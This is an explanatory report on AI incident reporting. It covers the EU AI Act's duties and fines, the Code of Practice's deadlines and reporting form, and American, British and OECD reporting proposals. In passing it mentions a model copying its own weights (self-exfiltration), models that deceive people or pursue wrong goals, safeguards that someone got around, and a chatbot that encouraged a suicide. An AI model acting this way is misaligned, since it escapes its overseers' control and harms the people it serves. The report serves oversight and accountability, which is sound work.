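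Under Recital 115, providers should report incidents that a model's *development* causes, which appears to conflict with Article 2(8). But Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before a model reaches the market, so the two can be reconciled by applying the recital to development that continues after release, such as further training of a model already on sale. Later tests of the same model are not exempt on that ground either. How far this extends to a substantially new version is less certain.

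A related problem is that a developer may use its best model internally for months, perhaps to write code or run experiments, before selling it to anyone. The Act treats a system as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use in the EU for its intended purpose, but it has no equivalent rule for models, which a provider can only place on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets the rules broadly, applying them to a model that a company uses in internal processes essential to a product or service for others, or in processes that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that helps only with the developer's own research might fall outside both descriptions.

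### Dates and fines

The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapter on these models took effect in 2025, while the article on fines and the chapter containing the Commission's powers to investigate took effect on 2 August 2026. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to adapt. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, though a law passed that summer postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

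The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in principle be fined €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. National authorities can fine providers of high-risk systems that fail to report, up to the same general ceiling.

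Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a provider only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers to a formal request for information, which may be easier to prove than a late report. If a provider outside the Code took three weeks to report a death, the Commission would have to show that the delay was undue, and Article 55 sets no deadline.

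## Proposals for mandatory reporting, 2024 to 2025

By March 2024, when the European Parliament approved the AI Act, the EU had settled which incidents companies would have to report. The United States had rules for a few industries, such as cars, but no general law that made a company tell an outside body when its AI hurt someone. That month, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) set out CSET's fullest case for such a law. CLTR made a similar case to the British government in June, and several other groups published their own designs. They agreed that news reports were not enough, but disagreed about who should report what, and to whom.

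### CSET's hybrid system

Dixon and Frase developed the hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting that they had suggested in 2023. For example, if a law required hospitals to report injuries caused by diagnostic AI, a hospital could still voluntarily report a scan that the software had delayed without harming the patient. A patient who suspected that the software had passed her over because of her race could file her own report, whatever the hospital did. All reports would go to an independent body, such as a government agency or a professional association. Dixon and Frase surveyed laws and bills in China, the EU, Brazil and Canada, and found that only the Chinese rules gave the public a way to report incidents. They also thought that voluntary reporting might soften companies' resistance to mandatory reporting.

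Much of their evidence for mandatory reporting comes from American hospitals. New York State, where reporting is mandatory, recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over roughly the same period, the Joint Commission, a national hospital accreditor that relies on voluntary reports, received reports of 176 in New York. Some of that gap may exist because the Joint Commission sought reports only of deaths and severe harm. New York also drew on its reports when it issued new procedures in 2001 to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or body part. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though a drop this small could be due to chance.

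The figures for cars have a similar weakness. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, investigated 42 crashes between 2016 and 2021 that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and by May 2023 it had recorded 522. These figures compare investigations with reports, and more of these cars were on the road by 2023. Even so, the agency almost certainly learned of crashes it would have missed without the order.

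American lawmakers had already decided that voluntary sharing was not enough in cybersecurity. Official guidance encouraged companies to exchange information about attacks, but companies were unsure what they could legally share. A 2022 law directs the federal cybersecurity agency to require critical infrastructure providers to report substantial attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Banks have 36 hours to tell their regulator about an incident. The EU's AI Act usually allows up to 15 days to report a serious incident.

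Dixon and Frase propose what they call a *federated* framework, in which one central authority would set minimum requirements and each agency or private body would adapt them. A transport regulator could add a question about the weather and a hospital regulator one about the patient's other illnesses, but both would classify the harm in the same way. The lack of such a framework has caused problems in American hospital reporting. More than half the states base their compulsory reporting on a standard list of serious events from the National Quality Forum, a non-profit, but many have added, dropped or reworded items, so their figures are hard to combine nationally. Wei and Heim found a similar problem in cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

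Dixon and Frase also proposed an independent agency, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate the causes of the most significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. To help investigators gather evidence, they would require companies to design AI systems in ways that make investigation easier. They also suggested exploring an equivalent of the flight recorder, which might save a snapshot of a model's technical data and surroundings at the time of an incident. Like the NTSB, the agency could recommend rules but not impose them.

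### What a report would contain

The 2024 paper left open which incidents companies would have to report and what they would have to disclose. In January 2025, Dixon and Frase offered a template with nine components, drawn from 12 databases and documents on AI and seven reporting systems in other industries.

An invented incident shows how the template works. A catering company uses an AI agent to order food for 40 schools in Ohio. On 3 March the wholesaler runs out of sunflower-seed spread, so the agent orders peanut butter instead but doesn't change the allergy labels. Eleven children have allergic reactions, and two of them spend the night in hospital.

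| Component | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss | Incident |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic and financial, reputational, public interest, human and fundamental rights, psychological | Physical and psychological (the children); reputational (the caterer) |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors | The agent treated a blank allergen field as "no allergens" |
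| | Other factors | No cook had to approve substitutions |
| Severity factors | Remediability | All the children recovered |
| | Level of severity | Two hospital stays, nine mild reactions |
| | Distribution of harm | Only children with peanut allergies |
| | Exposed population size | 11 harmed, of about 8,000 who were served the lunch |
| | Duration | Up to two days |
| | Optionality | Families could not see or refuse the substitution |
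| | Frequency | Once |
| Technical information | AI system card, AI model card, datasheet | Documents on the ordering agent, the model inside it and the model's training data |
| Context and circumstances | Goals and application purpose | Planning menus and ordering food |
| | Sector | School catering |
| | Start and end date | 3 March |
| | Location | Columbus, Ohio, United States |
| | Reporter | The caterer's safety manager |
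| | Existing safeguards and policies | Allergen check on planned menus, but not on substitutions |
| Entities and individuals | AI actors | Model developer, ordering-software company, caterer |
| | Affected stakeholders | Schoolchildren, who did not use the system themselves |
| Incident response | Mitigation, termination and so on | The caterer switched off automatic substitutions that afternoon |
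| Ethical impact | Assessment with a UNESCO tool or the OECD's AI principles | Completed later |

A local newspaper would probably report that an AI had fed peanuts to allergic children. The completed form also records the blank allergen field and the missing approval, which another caterer would need to know about. No single company could fill in the form, because the caterer knows its approval rules, the software company knows how the agent chooses products, and only the model's developer can describe the training data. Dixon and Frase would require companies to submit these technical documents, which they compare to nutrition labels, but they do not specify which company in the chain must file the report. They also do not combine the severity factors into a score, so a regulator would still have to decide whether eleven allergic reactions are worse than 3,000 wrongly refused loans.

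Dixon and Frase want compulsory reporting to cover near misses, because they resemble incidents in everything but the outcome and can reveal what prevented the harm. Under their proposal, the caterer would have had to report the peanut butter even if a cook had noticed it before lunch. The OECD, by contrast, classes near misses as hazards. Dixon and Frase define a hazard as an unsafe condition, such as the agent's tendency to ignore blank fields, and consider voluntary reporting more suitable for hazards. They would also exclude broader issues and hypothetical risks, which could overwhelm the system with reports.

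Without a minimum level of potential severity, near misses could also overwhelm CSET's mandatory reporting channel. CSET's example of a near miss is a driverless car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the junction, which might happen often in a large fleet. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm.

### CLTR's case to the British government

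Britain planned to leave AI largely to existing regulators, each dealing with its own field. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, published by CLTR in June 2024, warned that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would have no central, up-to-date picture of what was going wrong. Some regulators would collect some reports, but probably not those about new kinds of harm from the most advanced models. The paper identifies four kinds of incident that the department could miss:

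- failures in highly capable general models, such as bias or AI agents that pursue the wrong goals
- mistakes in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits
- misuse, such as disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply and tell a great deal about themselves

Shaffer Shane illustrated the last of these with the case of a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to take his own life in 2023.

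The paper opens by claiming that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in AI systems since 2014. According to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*, the figure comes from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which draws on 150,000 news sources. Shaffer Shane therefore had to rely on news reports to argue that ministers should stop learning about AI failures from the news. The monitor also covers more than failures. The British entries that Computing mentioned included a government algorithm that wrongly flagged about 200,000 people for possible benefit fraud, a fake video of Keir Starmer abusing his staff, and Network Rail's use of facial recognition on passengers. The fraud algorithm made mistakes, and whoever produced the video misused a working tool, but the cameras may have worked as Network Rail intended.

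Shaffer Shane recommended three steps:

1. Have government bodies report incidents in their own use of AI. This could extend the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies describe the algorithms they use.
2. Ask regulators and consult experts to find out where the most worrying gaps are.
3. Build a team in DSIT that can monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. It would begin with the most urgent gap and could eventually collect reports from every regulator.

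None of these modest steps would by itself require a private company to report anything. A company whose companion chatbot had encouraged a user to harm himself, for example, would have had no new duty to report it. But a government can presumably order its own departments to report incidents without a new law, and doing so would give it some experience before it required others to report.

### Four other designs

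Other proposals addressed different concerns. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, wanted governments to have the information that developers of the most powerful models have. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal to Congress published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, described a national reporting hub that anyone could use. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, addressed only extreme threats to national security. At Stanford, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, borrowed an approach from medicine, where regulators collect reports of "adverse events" to find out what drugs and devices do once people are using them.

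| Proposal | What they would report | Who reports | Who receives the reports | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Incidents, near misses, dangerous abilities, safety tests, safeguards and training plans | Developers of frontier models | Government, with part of the information also going to independent experts and other contributing developers | Not necessarily, but developers that do not contribute receive nothing |
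| Croxton and colleagues | Incidents and hazards, as the OECD defines them | Companies, researchers, civil society and the public | Probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but does not regulate | No |
| Ortega | Any event that weakens a company's argument that its model poses no national security risk | Providers of publicly released frontier models | A government agency that can investigate and order changes | Yes, within 24 hours |
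| Gailmard and colleagues | Severe events, narrowly defined, and milder ones | Developers and the people and organisations that use AI | Government agencies | For severe events only |

Kolt and colleagues propose that companies report extensively before anything goes wrong. If tests showed that an unreleased model could deceive people or help someone build a weapon, its developer would tell the government, independent experts and other developers. It would share details of the model's training only with the government. Other developers would receive safety information only if they contributed their own, so that none could learn from others' failures while hiding its own. This rule may appeal least to the leading company, because it has the most information to give away and may learn little from the others.

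Safety information is also hard to separate from commercial information. A better way of making a model follow instructions, for example, is a safeguard that also improves the product. Kolt and colleagues gave examples of this overlap from cybersecurity and biology, but offered no precise rule for deciding what a competitor may see.

The hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed relies on making reports easy and rewarding to submit. The form would have room for plenty of information but require very little. People could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and employees who reported a credible threat would have legal protection against retaliation. Contributors might also get earlier or fuller access to the data. A company could refuse to share even a redacted version of its report with other contributors, but it would then lose its own privileged access.

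Croxton and colleagues estimated the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. They based the lower figure on the initial funding of the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that Gailmard and colleagues describe as underfunded. For the upper figure, they used the federal programme for reporting cyberattacks as a reference. That programme had $73.9 million in 2024, but reporting to it is compulsory and it has to write its own regulations.

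Ortega, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, has the most unusual definition of an incident, which depends on what a company has claimed about its model. Before releasing a frontier model, the company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose a serious threat. The case might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a programmer without security training to find and exploit a software flaw in realistic conditions. If such a programmer then used the model to do so, the company would have to report an incident, even if the programmer had attacked nobody. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and examine the model, including some of its internal workings. It could then order every relevant company to fix the same weakness.

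This definition is specific to each model and does not require anyone to get hurt first, which matters when the worst outcome is thousands of deaths. Ortega thought the models of early 2025 probably did not pose such threats but later ones might. The weakness is that a company writes its own case, so it could have few incidents to report by making few and narrow claims, unless someone else could reject an inadequate case. Ortega's plan covers only models that the public can use, though Ortega notes that companies could write similar cases for internal use.

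Gailmard and colleagues were more worried about reports that are useless or never filed. They advised starting with a short list of severe events that companies must report and a voluntary channel for the rest, because broad or vague duties encourage superficial compliance. Agencies that can already recall products or punish deception could then use the reports to decide where to act. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended strengthening the federal government's capacity to respond to AI incidents but, as Gailmard and colleagues observed, did not recommend a full reporting system.

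The schemes proposed by Ortega and by Kolt and colleagues apply only to frontier models. They would not have covered the algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which was far less advanced than a frontier model. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* warns that harm will continue if policymakers neglect careless uses of less powerful systems, and recommends a reporting regime partly for that reason.

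### The OECD's common form

The OECD left the choice of institutions to governments and worked on the form. In February 2025 Perset and colleagues published a common reporting framework of 29 criteria. They started with 88, taken from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own monitor, its scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal for product recalls. They kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three of these sources, or if it supplied an essential detail that the others lacked. The criteria fall into eight groups:

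- basic details such as the title and date
- the harm
- the people affected and the AI principles at stake
- the economic setting
- the data
- the model
- the system's task and output
- anything else, such as what people did in response

Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory, meaning that a report is incomplete without them. The OECD cannot require anyone to report, and it leaves governments to decide whether to make their own schemes compulsory. The criteria are meant to get countries asking the same questions before each builds a different system, because aligning those systems later would be expensive. If school caterers in Ohio and Osaka had trouble with the same ordering agent, for example, officials could then see that both reports described the same kind of failure.

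The OECD's framework covers hazards as well as incidents. Anyone may use it, which limits the questions it can include, since a parent, for example, cannot provide a datasheet. Perset and colleagues accepted that governments might want to ask people with inside knowledge further questions about causes and remedies, and CSET's template has fields for both. Frase and McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, contributed to the OECD's work, which helps explain why the forms are similar.

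### Where the designs conflict

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in American nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices:

1. Is the goal to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable?
2. Who submits reports, and who receives them?
3. Do the reports concern safety, security or people's rights?
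4. How far must events have gone, from a hazard to a near miss to actual harm?
5. Is reporting voluntary or mandatory?
6. Is the reporter named, known only to the recipient, or anonymous?
7. What happens next? The recipient might share the information, publish it, carry out an audit or take regulatory action.

The first answer constrains most of the others, because learning and accountability often require opposite designs. Wei and Heim's cases show which combinations other industries have found workable. The two did not pick a best design for AI or ask whether reporting is worth its cost compared with other safeguards.

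Croxton and colleagues relied on voluntary reports, and Ortega wanted compulsory ones. Most of the industries that Wei and Heim studied use both. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which have to report, file about 90% of the reports in the main American database on drugs and medical devices. But a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife found that at least ten other systems supplemented the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed. A purely voluntary AI hub could attract few companies, as the American railway scheme did, and a purely compulsory one would depend on what companies noticed and recognised as reportable.

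Compulsory systems in these industries generally cover serious harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. Researchers broadly agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. Gailmard and colleagues stayed close to this pattern, but Dixon and Frase would make near-miss reporting compulsory, and Ortega would go further. The case for departing from the pattern is strongest for catastrophic risks and much weaker for a system that recommends films. A hospital can learn from a serious error and prevent another, but a society may not want to wait for an AI-assisted pandemic before learning how to prevent one.

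The proposals are harder to reconcile on who should receive the reports. Regulators usually run mandatory reporting systems because they can enforce the duty to report. Bodies without enforcement power tend to win more trust. They also have less reason to discourage reports, whereas a regulator may fear that a rising count will make it look incompetent. Ortega would let one agency receive a company's report, investigate the company and order it to change, while CSET would leave investigations to a separate body.

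Croxton and colleagues chose NIST to host the hub because, like NASA in aviation, it does not punish anyone. But their proposal would let the hub's staff pass reports to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which take enforcement action, with only a general request to minimise retribution. The FAA, by contrast, promises American pilots that it will not use their reports for enforcement. Without a similar promise, an AI company might well decide not to report incidents.

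The disagreement over whether reports should name the reporter arises mostly because there are different kinds of reporter. An engineer who thinks her employer is hiding a dangerous flaw may report it only if the employer won't find out that she did. A company with a legal duty to report can hardly do so anonymously, because the authority could not check whether it had complied. Wei and Heim found that most mandatory systems for companies either disclose the company's name or keep it confidential, and that anonymous reports make it hard or impossible to ask follow-up questions. CSET's template accommodates both kinds of reporter by making the name optional.

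### Objections and replies

Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, thought that CLTR's proposal made sense but warned, as Computing reported, against "drowning all parties involved in red tape". She argued that AI incidents will be harder to track than those in aviation or medicine because AI will be in every industry. The authorities may also have too few people to read the reports they receive. Gailmard and colleagues would deal with this by keeping the compulsory list short at first. Companies could also file a brief notice quickly and add details later, as the EU's AI Act allows. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center offers another way to save work. It takes reports of everything from pollution to railway accidents and forwards them to the right agency, so the people reporting don't have to work out which one that is.

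A short list helps only if it is clear. Wei and Heim recount that when NHTSA was vague about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same faults NHTSA had identified. An AI company could similarly dispute whether a harmful answer was a malfunction or merely a disappointing result.

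Lawsuits are a harder problem. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. Companies that expect litigation may also write less down, so even an honest report would contain little. Eight years after starting the AI Incident Database, McGregor thought that efforts to collect safety data had probably reached an impasse, and that companies needed to bring their lawyers and engineers closer together.

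Wei and Heim suggest that governments settle in advance what legal risks a report carries and consider limited protection for those who report voluntarily. For mandatory reports, they note that penalties for failing to report may work. Croxton and colleagues expected companies to report partly to win public trust and favour with enforcement agencies, though these benefits are small compared with the risk of giving a plaintiff evidence. Developers that share reports with one another might also face problems under competition law, which Wei and Heim list among the questions for governments to settle.

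Keeping reports out of court could make it harder for victims to prove their case. The parents of a child who ended up in hospital after the school lunch, for example, might need the caterer's report. Manufacturers have already used confidential settlements and court orders to hide product defects from the public, and broad legal protection for reports could make that easier. One compromise would be to keep the report itself out of court, so that the company could explain its mistake candidly to the authority, but leave the agent's logs and the caterer's emails available to the parents.

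The last objection is that reports could leak trade secrets or help criminals. Dixon and Frase conceded that a flight recorder for AI would raise both problems, and that companies would resist it unless both were solved. Most of the proposals would therefore limit who sees what. Kolt and colleagues would send commercially sensitive details only to government agencies that can protect them. Security flaws need particular care, because other companies must know about a safety problem to avoid it, but publishing a trick that defeats a model's safeguards also tells attackers how to use it. Wei and Heim add that problems in a model's behaviour are harder to fix than ordinary software flaws, so a published trick might keep working for some time. Many useful warnings carry no such risk. For example, other caterers don't need to see the ordering agent's code to learn that it ignores blank allergen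 fields.

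## How the EU set deadlines and a reporting form, 2025

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not define the phrase. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, sets deadlines in days. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it are called *signatories*. One of its three chapters, Safety and Security, applies only to models with systemic risk, and Commitment 9 in that chapter covers serious incidents.

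### How the commitment changed between drafts

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting. The group, which included Oliver and Peukert, presented a third draft in March 2025. Nine of its members were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter.

| Subject | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
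| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Governance, including incident reporting | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Bengio is a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. Anderljung co-wrote the 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues, which covered near misses as well as incidents.

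The first draft, from November 2024, also mentioned near misses. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from that December, commenters on the first draft liked the idea of a reporting commitment. But they wanted to know what counted as a serious incident, and how companies should find and report one.

The second draft adopted the Act's definition of a serious incident but set no deadlines in days. Whether a delay was undue depended on how serious the incident was, whether it was still going on, and whether the AI Office or anyone else could do something about it. Two companies could weigh these factors differently, so one might report a death within a week and the other after two months, and both could claim to have met their commitment.

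| | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | No fixed deadline | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Later reports | Updates "where appropriate" | Every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Near misses | Companies "encouraged" to report them | Only as background to a serious incident |
| Search for incidents | Focused on deaths, injuries, infrastructure, property and the environment | No such focus |
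| Reports already filed under another law | The company could send the same report | No such option |
| Keeping records | At least 12 months | At least five years |

The second draft left infringements of fundamental rights out of the main search because they are harder to identify, which is still true. If a landlord uses a model to choose tenants and it keeps rejecting people with foreign names, the developer may see nothing unusual in any single conversation. The final text sets a 15-day deadline for reporting such infringements, but a company can meet that deadline only if it realises an infringement has occurred.

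If a chatbot tells a man to clean his bath with a mixture that gives off chlorine gas, but his wife reads the warning on the bottle in time, the final text does not require the developer to report the near miss. If someone else later follows the same advice and ends up in hospital, the developer should include what it knows about the earlier case in its report on the injury.

### How signatories must look for incidents

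Much of the harm a model causes happens inside other companies' products, where its developer may not know about it. Measure 9.1 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* therefore requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. The volunteers who turn newspaper stories into entries in the AI Incident Database may be helping these companies find incidents. Signatories must also consider the Code's suggested methods for monitoring a model after its release.

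The same measure requires signatories to tell others, including users and the businesses that build on their models, about any channels for reporting to the company or the authorities. The brewery with the exploding boiler would still have no duty to tell the model's provider, but it would at least know whom to tell. The measure is limited, though, because it applies to direct channels "if available" and does not expressly require a company to create one.

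The second draft had also asked companies to set aside enough resources to investigate any suspicion that their model was involved in a serious incident. The final text asks for resources appropriate to how severe the incident was and how much the model was involved. A company may not know how much its model was involved until it has investigated, so the older wording was arguably more useful at the start of an investigation.

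The chapter's tenth recital gives a good reason for keeping track of relevant information before any incident occurs. Information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered, and it may be lost or overwritten by the time a company hears of the harm. For example, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days may be unable to explain an injury that it learns about after six weeks.

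### What a report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information, which signatories provide "to the best of their knowledge":

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. what material the company has that shows the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
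8. the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around
9. any patterns from the company's monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses

The first report needs only the first seven items. This lets a company report an incident before it understands what went wrong, and if it lacks some of the seven, it can say so. Press reports rarely contain the eighth item, which the company is usually best placed to supply. But a developer whose model runs inside another firm's software may not have the inputs, and the Code does not oblige the other firm to hand them over.

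Under the seventh item, a developer that discovers a way to use its model to attack hospital computers could recommend that the AI Office warn hospitals, or other developers whose models might have the same weakness. The Code does not require the AI Office to follow the recommendation or reply to it. Under Article 73, by contrast, a national authority has seven days to act on a report about a high-risk system.

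### The deadlines and what starts the clock

Measure 9.3 sets four deadlines for the first report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Latest date for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

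In each case, the days run from when the signatory becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". This is later than under Article 73, where the count starts when the company becomes aware of the incident itself. If a developer reads about a death on 1 May and discovers on 20 May that its model was involved, it has until 30 May to report. A company that investigates slowly therefore gets more time, although it would break its promise if it didn't look for incidents at all.

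The reporting duty also applies if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even indirectly. The deadlines have an exception for "exceptional circumstances", which the measure does not define.

Three of the four deadlines match those in Article 73, but the Code adds a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. These include the copying of a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. The category covers copying by an outsider and copying by the model itself, and the Code calls the latter self-exfiltration.

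It is unclear whether this category adds a new reportable event or only a deadline. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents, and the Code's glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority. Since theft alone is not normally a serious incident under the Act, a company could argue that it need not report a thief who had copied its model's weights but not yet used them. Measure 9.3 reads more naturally as a promise to report such a theft, because it lists a breach alongside a death as a trigger for a report. The chapter's ninth recital also favours interpretations that help to assess and reduce systemic risks. But the Commission can fine a company only under the Act, where the narrower definition applies.

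Commitment 9 raises a similar question about testing. It applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which according to the first recital includes development before a model reaches the market. The Act exempts research and testing at that stage, so a signatory may have promised to report a laboratory accident that the law would let it keep secret. The incidents of 2026 made both questions more urgent.

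A company that meets the deadlines may still not have complied with the Act, because the Code's objectives state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). For example, if a model were helping someone to poison people and the company waited until the tenth day to report the first death, the AI Office could still call the delay undue.

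### An example from first suspicion to final report

Suppose an Austrian hiking app uses a signatory's model to plan routes in 2026. The app is not a high-risk system, so only the model's developer has a duty to report.

| Date | What happens | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | The app sends a walker along a path closed because of avalanche danger. An avalanche seriously injures him. | Nothing yet, because the developer does not know |
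| Monday 9 March | The developer's staff read a local news story that blames a hiking app. They ask the app company which model it uses. | Signatories must review media reports |
| Thursday 12 March | The app company names the model and sends its logs. The model had mistaken the closure notice for an old one. | The clock starts. A report on the injury is due by 27 March |
| Monday 16 March | The walker dies, and the developer finds out the same day. | The shorter deadline for a death now applies |
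| Friday 20 March | The developer sends its first report to the AI Office. | Items 1 to 7, with any gaps noted |
| Friday 17 April and Friday 15 May | The developer sends updates while it looks for the root cause. | An update at least every four weeks |
| Friday 29 May | The developer finishes correcting how the model reads dated notices, and checks for similar errors in other apps. | The incident is resolved, so the updates can stop |
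| Tuesday 28 July | The developer sends its final report. | All nine items, within 60 days of resolution |

The Code does not specify what happens to the deadline when an injury becomes a death. If the ten days run from 12 March, when the developer learned that its model was involved, the report is due on Sunday 22 March. If they run from the death, it is due on 26 March. The developer reports on 20 March, which meets either deadline.

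That might still be too late if the staff had reason to suspect their own model earlier. If they had searched a customer list on 9 March and found the hiking app on it, the AI Office could argue that the developer had a reasonable suspicion that day, which would bring the deadline for reporting the death forward to 19 March. A careful company would count from the first day it had grounds to suspect its model.

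The AI Office hears of the death four days after it happens, but may have to wait until late July, or much longer, for a full explanation. An incident is resolved when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce any related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for these measures, and the company is the first to judge whether it has done enough. Reports every four weeks would at least make a long delay obvious.

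If the same error had sent other walkers onto closed paths that month, the developer could have covered those incidents in the same reports, as long as it met the deadlines for the first incident. It must keep each record for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the record, whichever is later, so it would have to keep the final report until at least 28 July 2031.

### The Commission's form

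The reporting duty had applied for three months before the Commission published an official form. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the publication to 4 November 2025. The form follows Commitment 9, and providers can use it to show compliance with Article 55. The Commission issued it in PDF and Word and intended it to make reports more consistent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

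The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the form has no field for the stage of the report, even though a company may send a first report, several updates and a final report on the same incident. The Commission's separate draft form for high-risk systems, the *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), does have one. It also has fields for the date of the incident, the date and time of its detection, and the date on which the "manufacturer" became aware that it had to report. Officials can use these dates to check quickly whether a report is late. The word "manufacturer" is probably left over from the forms for medical devices.

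The Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code and its second draft contain the same statement. act legal compares this to the EU's data protection law, under which a company that reports a data breach does not automatically face a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

The statement offers much less protection than the FAA's promise to American pilots. The AI Office, which also enforces the rules, has not promised to keep the reports out of enforcement. If the hiking developer's report showed that the company had known for a year about the problem with dated notices, the report would not count as a confession, but the facts in it could support a fine. The Act's confidentiality rules limit what officials may disclose, but they do not stop the walker's family from suing or asking a court for the company's own records.

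How useful the reports are also depends on whether the AI Office has enough people to read them. In a statement published with the Code, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter praised the office's staff but thought there were too few. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole AI Act team to 200. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Without a higher threshold or some other filter, the office could receive reports about many models that were no longer among the most advanced.

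They also recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, who could stay anonymous. This matters because the company initially decides whether its model was involved in an incident, and an engineer who disagrees may be the only other person who has seen the evidence. The AI Office launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral had committed to signing the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

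Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still report incidents. Meta, for example, must comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance by appropriate methods other than the Code. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies outside the Code compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain any gaps. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they operate.

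The Code's deadlines do not bind these companies, but they may still influence what counts as undue delay. If a non-signatory took 40 days to report a death, the AI Office could point out that several of its competitors had agreed to report deaths within ten days. The company would then need to justify the delay on grounds other than its refusal to sign. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

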